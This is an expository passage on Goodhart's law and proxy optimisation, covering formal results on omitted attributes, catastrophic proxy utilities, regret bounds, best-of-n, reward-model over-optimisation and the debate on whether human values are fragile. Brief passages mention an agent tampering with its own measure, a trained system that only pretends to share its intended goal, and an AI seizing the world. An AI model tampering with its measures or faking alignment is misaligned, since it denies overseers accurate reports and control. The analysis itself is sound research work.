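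Here the loss has a limit, but the main theorem gives a condition under which V can end up as low as one likes. The condition is that, for every level v, the worlds that meet the cost limit and have a V of at least v, ignoring the floors, form a compact (closed and bounded) set. When it holds, for any U that omits an attribute and any level v, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimising U leaves V at or below v. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one such U.

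Compactness roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either bad or impossible with the available resources. Diminishing returns can produce this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the V gained per unit of cost from raising it. Compactness holds if V and the cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the cost of raising any attribute never falls towards zero, and each sensitivity never increases as its attribute grows and approaches zero. Raising a mentioned attribute then brings ever smaller benefits, while each further cut to an omitted one still does substantial harm.

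### How far an omitted good can fall

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. V is x + y, and a world is affordable if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best world by V has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness pushes beauty down to its floor:

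| Floor for beauty | Happiness at U's peak | V at U's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The lower rows illustrate the unlimited harm in the theorem. With a floor of 0, whether optimisation does harm depends on the starting world. Optimisation lowers V from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts at (2, 2). The theorem proves only that a low enough floor would make optimisation harmful, and actual floors may not be that low.

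Neth also objects that compactness excludes every V with a lower limit. He replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which ranks worlds in the same order but lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, because every feasible world has a V above 0 and feasible worlds can have arbitrarily little beauty. The peaks of U and V stay where they were, but with a floor of 0, the regret shrinks from about 2.4 to 0.013.

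Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires every feasible world that is best by V to have at least one omitted attribute above its floor. The peaks then cannot coincide, because U's peak has every omitted attribute at its floor. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible world with this attribute at its floor is worse than today's. U's peak is then worse than the present world. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

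Unlike compactness, these conditions separate regret from loss relative to the present. However, Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion it is meant to support, so the argument depends on whether it is true of a particular good. In Neth's example, a university department maximises its number of publications and ignores their significance. Plausibly, no number of insignificant papers could make up for the lost significance. But if U omits a minor good, a much richer world without that good may well be better than today's.

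Leaving an attribute out of U can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, x + y cannot exceed 5, V is x + 2y, and U counts only y. A unit of resources adds twice as much to V when spent on y as when spent on x, so both functions peak where x is at its floor. The peaks coincide whatever the floors are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every attribute that U omits unchanged. Any gain in U is then a gain in V, provided U ranks the remaining options as V does. In the recommendation example, this rule would prevent any improvement, because the starting world already uses the whole budget. The second remedy is to change U repeatedly. Under suitable smoothness and curvature assumptions, V converges to its maximum if U always mentions only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity and the robot holds the rest fixed. The recommender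 could trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, which would raise V from 16 to 18, and then do the same with well-being and engagement quality, which would raise V to 20.

This remedy requires someone to know the sensitivity of every attribute. Neth objects that people use a simplified objective because they can't measure such things. He suggests the less demanding rule of stopping when V starts to fall and then looking for a better objective. Even that requires people to notice the fall in time and attribute it to the optimisation.

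### The right goods in the wrong proportions

U may also depend on everything that V does but weigh it differently. Cross and colleagues examine this case in what they call the attributes framework, where U and V are both continuous and rise with every attribute, so they can only disagree about trade-offs.

The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible combinations from which no attribute can rise without another falling. A U that rises with every attribute always peaks on this frontier, because from any other point the optimiser could raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible region is bounded, the frontier determines how bad the outcome can be. For any level η below the highest attainable V, some U of this kind drives expected V to η or below if and only if V is at most η somewhere on the frontier. The result holds for every optimiser and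 base distribution, in the limit of unlimited optimisation. They prove it by constructing, for any point on the frontier, a U whose contour touches the feasible region only there.

Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its utility depends on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. Every point on the curved frontier is the peak of some U that rises with both meals and satisfaction, including the point where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

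Some numbers show how this can happen. Measure meals m and satisfaction q from 0 to 10, let m² + q² be at most 100, and set

U = m + q³/2000

More satisfaction always raises U. But starting from ten units of meals and no satisfaction, raising q to 1 costs 0.05 units of meals and adds only 0.0005 to U. No other point on the frontier does better than (10, 0), so the optimiser gives up satisfaction entirely. Two versions of V give different verdicts on the result:

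| V | Average over all feasible combinations | At U's peak | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + q | 8.49 | 10.00 | 14.14 |
| √m + √q | 3.86 | 3.16 | 5.32 |

The worst point on the Pareto frontier can be better or worse than a feasible combination chosen uniformly at random, depending on how the goods are valued. It is better by the simple sum, but worse if each good has diminishing returns, because the first units of satisfaction are the most valuable.

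The loss in V also depends on the shape of the frontier. One pair of functions from the paper is V = 2a + b and U = a + 2b. If a² + b² can be at most 100, V is 17.9 at U's peak, or 80% of its maximum. If instead a + b can be at most 10, the optimiser puts everything into b, and V is 10 out of a possible 20, which is also the average V of a random feasible combination. The same mistake in the weights loses much more V when the frontier is straight, because no mix of a and b then gives a higher U than b alone.

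Maximising U can push V to its lowest value in the feasible region only if the region contains a point that is neither better nor worse than any other point on every attribute. Cross and colleagues consider such regions possible but not very natural. The restaurant's worst outcome, no meals and no satisfaction, can never be the peak of a U that rises with both. The theorem from Cross and colleagues shows only that a harmful U exists, not that training or design is likely to produce one. If every attribute can reach its maximum in the same world, the frontier is a single point, and every utility function that rises with all the attributes peaks there.

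### When V keeps a share

The resource model assumes that each unit of resources serves only one of the two utility functions, but some goods serve both. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on whether humanity will reach a near-best future, calls these "hybrid goods". For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

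Suppose a unit of resources can add 1 to U, 1 to V, or 0.9 to each through a hybrid good. With ten units, making only hybrids scores 9 on both functions, while an even split between U and V scores 5 on both. But an optimiser that cares only about U will use all ten units for U alone, which scores 10 on U and 0 on V. If hybrids added 1.01 to U instead of 0.9, it would make only hybrids, and V would be 9. Hybrid goods therefore raise V at U's peak only if they are the most efficient way to raise U. Otherwise, someone has to give the optimiser a reason to choose them.

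Some things that V values, such as knowledge or feats of engineering, may be useful for almost any goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to make the future better, but not enough to make it near-best. For example, someone who wants books in order to be well read will own far fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about self-interest. Humanity has become vastly richer although hardly anyone aimed to enrich the whole world. But people who pursue their own good have little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and may create bad lives that do benefit them, such as those of digital servants.

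U may also need only a small share of the resources. If U stops rising once it has 3 units out of 10, every world that gives it at least 3 ties for first place, and V can be anything from 0 to 7 in those worlds. An optimiser that cares only about U has no reason to choose the world where V is 7, but even a slight concern for V would lead it to choose that one.

Diminishing returns are not enough by themselves, since an optimiser that values only its own goods will spend its last unit on them however little that unit adds. Combined with a small concern for V, they can be very powerful. Let x be the resources spent on U's own goods and y those spent on V's, and let

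U = √x + 0.1 · y

The optimiser spends its first 25 units on its own goods and everything after that on V's:

| Total resources | Spent on U's own goods | V | V's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 975 | 97.5% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the argument that even a weak wish to do good might eventually determine most spending in a very rich future, because selfish wants usually become less urgent as people get richer. They accept that most resources will probably go towards satisfying the preferences that weaken most slowly with wealth, but doubt that these will be altruistic. Some people may want ever more copies of themselves, more galaxies to own, or larger monuments than their rivals have. Current evidence gives the argument little support. By the essay's estimate, billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion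 a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

A designer could also put V into the objective on purpose, but then the form of the mixture is crucial. With ten units of resources, compare

U = 0.51x + 0.49y and U = 0.51 · ln x + 0.49 · ln y

The weighted sum gives V nothing, because each unit is worth slightly more when spent on x. The logarithmic version gives V 4.9 of the 10 units, in line with its weight of 49%. If V's weight were only 10%, it would still get one unit. An agent might also divide its resources into fixed shares and optimise each share for a different goal.

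If half of all resources go to V, and V is proportional to the resources spent on it, the world achieves half of the best possible V, however strongly the agent optimises the other half for something else. That optimisation may leave almost no V in the other half, but it brings the total below half of the best possible V only if V counts what happens there as bad.

### Trade between value systems

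Trade can lead U's optimisers to promote V even if they don't care about it, as long as someone else does and has something to offer them. The companion essay *No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether a minority with the right values could still reach that range by bargaining with everyone else.

In the main example, most people want a future that is good by common-sense standards, for which the Milky Way would be enough, while a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, each gets almost everything it wants.

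Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies and the majority cares only about the nearest 20. The majority owns 15 of these and 975 distant ones. The minority owns 5 near galaxies and 5 distant ones, and values all galaxies equally. If the minority exchanges its near galaxies for all the majority's distant ones, the majority goes from 75% of its best outcome to 100%, and the minority goes from 1% to 98%. The minority gains from any exchange that brings it more than 5 galaxies, so the two can bargain over how many the majority gives up.

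The essay gives reasons to expect more such trades. Superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts, and vast numbers of AI delegates could search for deals that benefit both sides. For example, if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it cheaply, the few who do care could pay them to do so.

Trade works much less well if both sides value every additional galaxy as much as the last. In the example, each galaxy the minority gained would then be an equal loss for the majority, and the minority would stay at 1%. Hybrid goods could still help, but Forethought doubts they would do much if each side's ideal use of resources is very specific. Similar values can even make a deal harder. Two people who each want the universe to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

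The share of resources that people with the right values hold before any trade is then crucial. The essay's rough guess is that if one person in N is altruistic in the relevant way, altruists make up about 10 in N of the people whose wants grow in proportion to resources. They would be overrepresented in that group but could still be a small part of it.

Bargaining can also fail because of threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Even if nobody carries out such threats, people with the right values may lose most of what they own to extortion. If some people do carry them out, the damage can be out of proportion to the resources involved. Suppose that, after the trade above, executed threats use up 10 of the minority's 980 galaxies, and that each of those 10 is bad enough to cancel out 100 good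 ones. The minority's V would then be 970 − 1,000 = −30, which is worse than an empty universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth, and they are not sure that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to all sides.

Bargaining also requires that people with the right values have some power. If only a few people control the future, they might all lack those values. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, even if the majority would lose almost nothing by allowing it.

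The timing of a bargain affects its result. People who are not yet very rich might be content with a modest share, because most of what they want takes few resources. Once they have that, the amount they can get of whatever they still want may grow in proportion to their resources, so they would have much less reason to give up distant galaxies.

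## How close two functions must be for one's peak to be good by the other

People who design U to match V usually hope that optimising U will be almost as good by V as optimising V itself. This is guaranteed if the two functions give every world nearly the same score, but not if their scores are only close on average.

### Closeness at every world

Suppose U and V differ by at most e at every available world. Let u be the world at U's peak and v the world at V's peak. Then

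V(u) ≥ U(u) − e ≥ U(v) − e ≥ V(v) − 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the difference, and the middle step uses the fact that no world has a higher U than u. The regret is therefore at most 2e, however many worlds there are and however thorough the search is. If e is 3 points on a 100-point scale, the optimised world is at most 6 points below the best one by V. This bound can't be improved, because if two worlds have a V of 50 and 44 and both have a U of 47, the search may return the one that is 6 points worse.

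The forum post *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, which proves this result for an agent choosing a policy, also shows that U and V don't need to be close everywhere. The regret is at most the amount by which U is below V at v plus the amount by which U is above V at u. Errors at other worlds don't matter as long as u still has the highest U. For example, let V be 1 at position 1 on a line and 0 everywhere else. A U that is 0.999 at position 1, 0.001 at position 0.999 and −10 at position 2 has an error of 10, but its peak is still at position 1. A U that is 1 at position 0.999 and 0 everywhere else has no error above 1, but V is 0 at U's peak.

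The same proof works for any other world v, such as the present one. If U underrates the present world by at most 2 points and overrates the chosen world by at most 3, the chosen world is at most 5 points worse than the present. The post therefore suggests giving low scores to unfamiliar options when in doubt, while taking care not to underrate what people already do.

Abram Demski objected in the comments that a limit on the error at every world is unrealistic. People are more likely to have a U whose average error is low across the plans that humans might think of, but whose error is very large in a few cases, such as when an agent tampers with its own measure. An agent that maximises U may well choose one of those cases. Another commenter thought the result covers only the regressional type of Goodhart's law. The proof doesn't depend on why U and V differ, but the other types can produce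 large errors, which makes the proof's premise less likely to hold.

### Small compared with what?

A small e guarantees little if V itself varies little. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that if a reward function is multiplied by a tiny number, the result and its negative are almost equal everywhere but rank all policies in opposite orders. Conversely, multiplying a function by a thousand takes it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Skalse and colleagues therefore remove the differences that never affect the ranking, rescale both functions to a common size and then measure the distance between them. They prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret.

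The relevant spread is between the values of V an agent can attain, which may be much narrower than the range of scores. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves between three states. The common state scores 0, and the agent needs many steps to leave it. It then reaches an intermediate state that scores −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal that scores M. From the goal it returns to the common state.

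Suppose M is 20 and the agent needs 98 steps on average to leave the common state. A full cycle takes 100 steps and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step, which is the best attainable V. Now let U equal V except that the intermediate state scores +1 instead of −1. Staying there for ever earns a U of 1 per step, while cycling earns only 0.21, so optimising U produces a V of −1, the worst possible. The error of 2 is small compared with the goal's 20 points but larger than the whole range of attainable V, which runs from −1 to 0.19. The theorem's bound of 4 is also wider than that range, so it rules out nothing here.

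Marklund and colleagues argue that this kind of error is natural. A person who eats vegetables for their health may appear to enjoy them, and a system that learns from choices may then treat the means as an end. They prove that mixing any fixed amount of this confusion into U, however small, leads to the worst policy if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

### Closeness on average

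Suppose there are a million equally likely worlds, with V spread evenly from 0 to just below 1. U equals V except at the world where V is 0, where U is 1. The average difference between U and V is one in a million and their correlation is 0.999994, but the world that maximises U is the worst one by V.

A limited search would still do very well here. If we pick the world with the highest U from 1,000 draws, its V averages 0.998, because the sample seldom contains the bad world. With a million draws, the average falls to 0.37, and with no limit on the search it falls to 0.

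A version of the 2e bound holds for such searches. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between U and V under the base distribution. Best-of-n returns any given world with at most n times its base probability, so the mean squared difference at the chosen world is at most nε², and the mean difference is at most ε√n. The same bounds apply to whichever of the n worlds has the highest V, so the expected regret relative to that world is at most 2ε√n. In the example, ε is 0.001, so the bound is 0.06 for 1,000 draws and reaches 1, the whole scale, at 250,000 draws.

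Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the growth with √n can actually occur. For any number of draws n, there are functions with a root-mean-square error of at most ε for which best-of-n has a regret of ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. More draws also make the sample likelier to contain an excellent answer, so the best n balances this benefit against the growth in regret. Even at that n, the regret that best-of-n can guarantee shrinks only like ε^(2/3).

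A better method of selecting answers can improve on this, but Huang and colleagues show that the improvement has a limit. The limit depends on coverage, which is roughly how likely the base distribution is to produce the good answers. If a good answer has a base probability of one in a million and ε is 0.001, then for every method, some pair of functions that meets these conditions leaves a regret of at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

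The Boltzmann tilt also changes which errors matter. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the usual measures of prediction error don't suit the tilt, because its weights are exponential. At a strength of 10, an error at a world where U is 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as the same error at an equally common world where U is 0.

A designer can refit U as the search moves. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces over-optimisation to reward models that learn from one policy's answers and then score another's. Its method repeatedly retrains the reward model, giving more weight to examples the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't reveal errors in how the reward model scores kinds of answer that the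 original data never contained.

### One wrong score

Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test must be to exclude every catastrophic U. They call U catastrophic if unlimited optimisation for it brings expected V to its minimum, whatever the optimiser and for any base distribution that gives every world some chance. Their general definition of an optimiser includes one that jumps straight to one of U's peaks, so if there are finitely many worlds, U is catastrophic exactly when every world with the highest U has the lowest V.

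In the finite framework, U and V both run from 0 to 1, and the test guarantees that they differ at no more than a share β of the worlds. If V varies and no world has a V of 1, a catastrophic U can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of worlds, because this allows U to differ from V at one world. In the proof, U is 1 at the worst world and equals V everywhere else.

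Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction, where an agent controls two switches:

| Setting of the switches | V | A catastrophic U |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The functions agree on three settings out of four, but the optimiser chooses the fourth, which is the crash. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so a U that is wrong only about a catastrophic setting, and ranks it highest, would pass even a test that allows one error in a million.

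The more perfect worlds there are, the more worlds U can differ from V at without risking catastrophe. If V takes at least three different values and k worlds are perfect, a catastrophic U must differ from V at k + 1 worlds or more. No score can exceed 1, so a perfect world that keeps its score ties for first place. A catastrophic U must therefore lower the scores of all k perfect worlds and raise the score of a bad one.

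This protection depends on how the optimiser breaks ties. Suppose there are 1,000 perfect worlds and one terrible one, all equally likely, and U wrongly gives the terrible world a 1, the same score as the perfect ones. U is not catastrophic by the definition, and the tilt would end up in a perfect world 1,000 times out of 1,001. But another optimiser might break the tie in favour of the terrible world. The protection also disappears if U can give a score slightly above 1.

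### A thin spike

Such errors remain possible when worlds vary continuously, as real ones do. In the second framework, a world is a point in a cube with n coordinates, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. U and V are continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1. U passes the test if, for a world sampled from a distribution with a density, the probability that U and V differ by more than a tolerance α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that, for every V and any positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic U passes.

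The proof builds one in four steps:

1. Start with V, and trim its highest and lowest scores slightly, by at most half of α. No world now scores 1.
2. At a world where V is 0, add a cone-shaped spike that rises to 1. This is U's only peak.
3. Elsewhere, add a spike that goes down to 0, so that U uses the full scale.
4. Make both spikes so thin that a sample falls inside them with a probability below β.

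As optimisation increases, probability concentrates near the tip of the first spike, where V is close to 0. If testers already knew V's worst world, they could check it every time, and no U that passed would peak exactly there. But a U that passed could still peak right beside that world, where V is arbitrarily close to 0.

The spikes have to be very steep. If the error can't change quickly between nearby worlds, a large error must extend over a whole region, which sampling might find. Suppose that an error of 1 at some world implies an error above 0.5 wherever every coordinate is within 0.1 of that world's. Away from the edges, this region is a box with sides of 0.2. It takes up 20% of the space of worlds if there is one coordinate, about one part in 10 million if there are ten, and one part in 10⁶⁹⁹ if there are a thousand. A patient tester could probably find the error by uniform sampling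 with ten coordinates, but not with a thousand.

Requiring U to be within e of V at every world would exclude these functions, by the 2e bound, but this requirement is hard to verify. If 3,000 randomly chosen worlds show no disagreement, a tester can be about 95% confident that U and V disagree at fewer than one world in a thousand. But that result does not limit the largest error, because changing one function at a single world can change that error completely.

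Like the restaurant result, these theorems show only that catastrophic functions exist. Cross and colleagues admit that the spiked function is "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a prior, a distribution over the functions that training might produce. One possible prior gives more probability to functions that shorter programs can compute. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and a language with a one-word command for the spiked function would make that function likely. The choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes, so the answer depends on which functions real training methods tend to produce.

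*Formalizing the fragility of values* considers the approximate versions of human values that an AI system might plausibly end up with. It states the belief, without deriving it, that under strong optimisation a non-trivial fraction of them would lead to catastrophe and a non-trivial fraction to a good outcome.

### Smooth peaks

A more natural error moves the peak slightly instead of adding a new one. At a smooth peak, V is level, so a small step in any direction costs very little. If U's peak lies at a distance d from V's, and k is the curvature of V there (how quickly its slope changes), then

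V at U's peak ≈ highest V − ½ · k · d²

If V is the bell curve exp(−x²/2), where x is the distance from the peak in widths of the bell, its height and curvature at the peak are both 1. If U is the same bell moved by 0.1 widths, V at U's peak is 0.995, a regret of 0.005. The two bells differ by at most about 0.06, so the 2e bound on regret is about 0.12, or 24 times the actual regret. Doubling the displacement makes the actual regret about four times as large.

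For small smooth errors, how far the peak moves depends on the error's slope, not its size. If the error's slope is g at V's peak, the peak moves by about g/k and the loss is about g²/(2k). Adding 5 to every score causes no loss because a constant has zero slope. These estimates don't apply to a thin spike, because it is extremely steep and creates a new peak elsewhere.

*Formalizing the fragility of values* limits its claim that small changes have small effects to cases that resemble a convex loss function, which has no separate dips. When V has several hills, a small error can move the peak a long way. Suppose one hill has a height of 1 and another, far away, has a height of 0.99. If U adds 0.02 to the second hill, optimising U produces a very different world, but the regret is only 0.01.

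### Many dimensions

A world has many features, and U may be slightly wrong about each. Suppose V has a bell-shaped factor for every coordinate, and U's peak is 0.1 widths away from V's in each one. The result depends on whether V multiplies the factors or averages them:

| Coordinates | Distance between the peaks, in widths | V at U's peak, factors multiplied | V at U's peak, factors averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
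| 1 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 60.7% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.7% | 99.5% |

When the factors multiply, the error in each coordinate multiplies V by 0.995, so errors in a thousand coordinates reduce V to about 0.7% of its maximum (0.995^1,000 ≈ 0.007). To keep V at 99.5% with a thousand coordinates, U would have to be accurate to about 0.003 widths in each. Coordinates that U gets right don't reduce V, so if U is wrong about only ten of the thousand, V stays at 95.1%.

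This agrees with the 2e bound, because U and V now differ widely at some worlds. With a thousand coordinates and multiplied factors, V is 1 at its best world, but U is 0.007 there. With averaged factors, the largest difference between U and V stays at about 0.06 however many coordinates there are.

An optimised world can have a large regret and still be much better than a random one. Suppose that each coordinate in the base distribution is normally distributed around V's peak, with a standard deviation of one width. With a thousand multiplied factors, the average V is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. The world at U's peak has less than 1% of the best possible V, but that is still vastly more than the average.

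Whether U's peak is good by V also depends on more than how V ranks the worlds. Taking the logarithm of the multiplied V turns the product into a sum but leaves the ranking and both peaks unchanged. The best world then scores 0, the world at U's peak −5 and the average world −500. Optimising U now covers 99% of the distance from the average to the best, compared with 0.7% under the multiplied V. Two people, one with the multiplied V as their utility function and the other with its logarithm, would agree about every pair of worlds but disagree about risks. If they could swap the world at U's peak for a 1% chance of the best world and otherwise a random one, the first would accept and the second would refuse.

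## Whether human values are fragile under optimisation

If V is the product of a thousand factors, a small error in each can reduce V to almost nothing, whereas if V is their average, the same errors reduce it only slightly. People who believe human values are fragile think these values behave more like the product, so a world optimised hard for slightly different values would be worth little by ours.

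### The argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that human values are fragile in *Value is Fragile*, published in January 2009. He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals in detail. In his view, human value has several dimensions, and losing just one of them can be enough to make the future worthless, though he didn't claim this of every dimension.

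One of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom. An optimiser that shared all our values except this one might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. Another is consciousness. An optimiser that didn't value subjective experience might fill the universe with genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he says he doesn't know whether this is possible. He adds sympathy in his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, and says that losing any of the three would lose most of the future's expected value. He also thinks the reverse holds to some extent, since we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three.

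The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, describes the broader lesson that readers tend to take from Yudkowsky: extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to worthless or horrible places. In terms of U and V, the argument has four premises:

1. V has several essential parts, and a world that lacks one of them is worth almost nothing by V, however much it has of the others.
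2. U omits or distorts at least one essential part.
3. A strong enough search for high U ends in a world where that part is missing.
4. Something will search that strongly.

If all four are true, the world that results is worth almost nothing by V.

A world worth almost nothing need not be bad. Neither a universe of unconscious machines nor one endlessly repeated moment of bliss contains any suffering. The first is worth as much as an empty universe to anyone who values only experiences, and the second is worth much more than that to anyone who simply adds up happiness. If V is Yudkowsky's, the regret and the loss compared with today's world are enormous in both cases, but V need not be negative in either. A negative V would require something more, such as a reversed sign or suffering workers.

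### When one missing part ruins the rest

Suppose V has five parts, each scoring between 0 and 1, and each scores 0.5 today. An optimiser that ignores the fifth part raises the other four to 1. The result depends on how V combines the parts and on what happens to the fifth:

| World | V as a product | V as an average |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Fifth part stays at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
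| Fifth part falls to 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Fifth part falls to 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Losing one part removes a fifth of the best possible value if V is an average and all of it if V is a product, but the product falls to zero only if the fifth part does. If an optimiser leaves the fifth part unchanged, the world becomes 16 times as good as today's when V is a product. The argument therefore works only if there is a reason for the neglected part to disappear, and competition for resources is the obvious one.

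Boredom might survive even if no one valued it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essays argued that almost any goal-directed system needs to explore, because repeating the same action is a common way to fail. Another commenter thought that continued competition would keep the environment changing, so that learning, and therefore boredom, would always be useful. These are good reasons to expect something like boredom in an agent that is still looking for better ways to raise U. But if competition ends and the agent has found the best experience by its own standard, exploring further only uses up resources.

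### Which small changes are destructive

Carlsmith cites an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that these examples involve rather specific kinds of small difference, since each leaves out something important altogether. Grace compares this to describing a face in words and forgetting to mention the nostrils. A modern machine-learning system also represents faces imperfectly, but most of what it classifies as a face looks very much like one. She guesses that values learned from examples would be much closer to ours than values somebody wrote down.

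Grace's second objection is that the examples assume an AI that takes over the world quickly and keeps its values permanently. If AI systems become a large part of the world while people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors in the systems' values faster than the systems gain influence. The world already contains many powerful agents whose aims differ from most people's, such as corporations and political movements, and forces that bring them closer to what most people want, such as law and social pressure. Even if somewhat wrong values did become permanent, Grace thinks the result might still be a wondrous utopia, though not the best possible one.

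The most popular reply to her was that nobody has defined the distance between two sets of values. Descriptions that seem similar to us may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and worlds that we would find very different may be nearly identical in it. Another commenter answered that machine learning seems good at learning such distances, and expected a system with rich enough data to learn roughly the human concept of a tree. The first commenter agreed about trees but not about values, because people can't yet say what values are or check whether a machine has the right concept of them.

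Much of this exchange was about the standard of proof. The commenter who stressed distance considered an unverified match useless for safety, and compared relying on one to building the world's largest bridge by extrapolating from smaller ones. The other commenter was predicting what would probably happen. Both could be right, since learned values may well be close to ours even if nobody can confirm it beforehand.

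A further reply was that training may produce a system that only pretends to share the intended goal. Training then no longer keeps the system's real goal close to the intended one, so the two may have nothing in common. This would be a serious problem, but a different one from fragility, which concerns goals that are nearly right.

According to a later review of the discussion, the question "Is value fragile?" is incomplete. Fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when the motives of those who shape it change, so the answer depends on which change is meant and on how motives lead to outcomes. Someone who imagines handing a slightly wrong utility function to an all-powerful maximiser will say that value is fragile, but a person with exactly the same view of human values may disagree because they imagine many partly aligned systems that keep one another in check.

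Commenters on that review sketched a way to make the question precise, using the fact that V can curve more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose the curvature at V's peak is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and U's peak is 0.1 away from V's. By the earlier estimate for smooth peaks, this error lowers V by 0.5 if it lies in the first direction but by only 0.00005 if it lies in the second, a 10,000-fold difference. If physical or legal limits keep the optimiser from moving in the first direction, an error there does no harm. The harm therefore depends on whether the likely errors lie in directions where V curves sharply and the optimiser can move.

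Such estimates don't cover errors that create a new peak far away, and Yudkowsky now seems more concerned about those. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes in a later essay, he says that current technology is unlikely to produce the near miss the old thesis described, in which an AI values love and happiness but not music. He expects some parts of the utility function to be roughly right on the training data, but their maximum outside that data to be far from what the designers hoped for. If he is right, U and V aren't close at every world, so the guarantee on regret that relies on this closeness doesn't apply.

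### How strong the optimisation must be

A paperclip maximiser is a poor example of an agent with slightly different values from ours, because its goal has so little in common with ours that the difference matters even under weak optimisation. Trying to make paperclips produces little that people value, and few paperclips result from trying to make people happy. Two people who disagree only about whether well-being consists of pleasure or of satisfied preferences are a better example. They will support most of the same policies today, but their disagreement will start to matter when somebody can build new kinds of minds.

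In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it hardly matters which train a passenger takes. After that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, in opposite directions. Alexander suggests that moral theories all imply that it is good to give to charity and wrong to steal from the poor because people developed them to fit the same familiar cases. At the extremes, utilitarianism implies that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality implies that we should sing songs of praise for ever.

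Alexander sees a mild form of this in surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are. A millionaire with a loving family would score higher than a prisoner in chronic pain on all three measures, so a child who learns the word "happy" from such clear cases could take it to mean what any of the three measures.

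These different winners don't show that the top country by one measure does badly by another. Alexander recognises that his moral examples differ more sharply, and says that by religious standards a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is abominable rather than merely second best. The fragility argument depends on this kind of judgement about V at U's peak. Here the judgement comes from the content of the two theories, not from the fact that their peaks differ.

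He also points out a difficulty with using one's own values as V. His moral intuitions tell him to follow all the lines at once, which is easy until they separate. After that, every destination seems wrong to him. If a person's values give no consistent answer about extreme worlds, then V is undefined at U's peak rather than low, at least until the person decides how to extend those values.

### From correlation to worthlessness

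The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument is the extremal type of Goodhart's law. If extreme optimisation searches a much larger set of options than the one in which U and V correlate, a maximal U may be no evidence about V. We should then expect V to be what it would be at a random point in the larger set. Since a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to us, we should expect the same of the optimised world.

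This argument applies the independence model from the dispute over siren worlds to the whole universe. But it doesn't show that U and V are independent there, and in the jointly normal model a positive correlation remains useful no matter how wide the search is. Carlsmith himself says that the argument is not airtight and that someone would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

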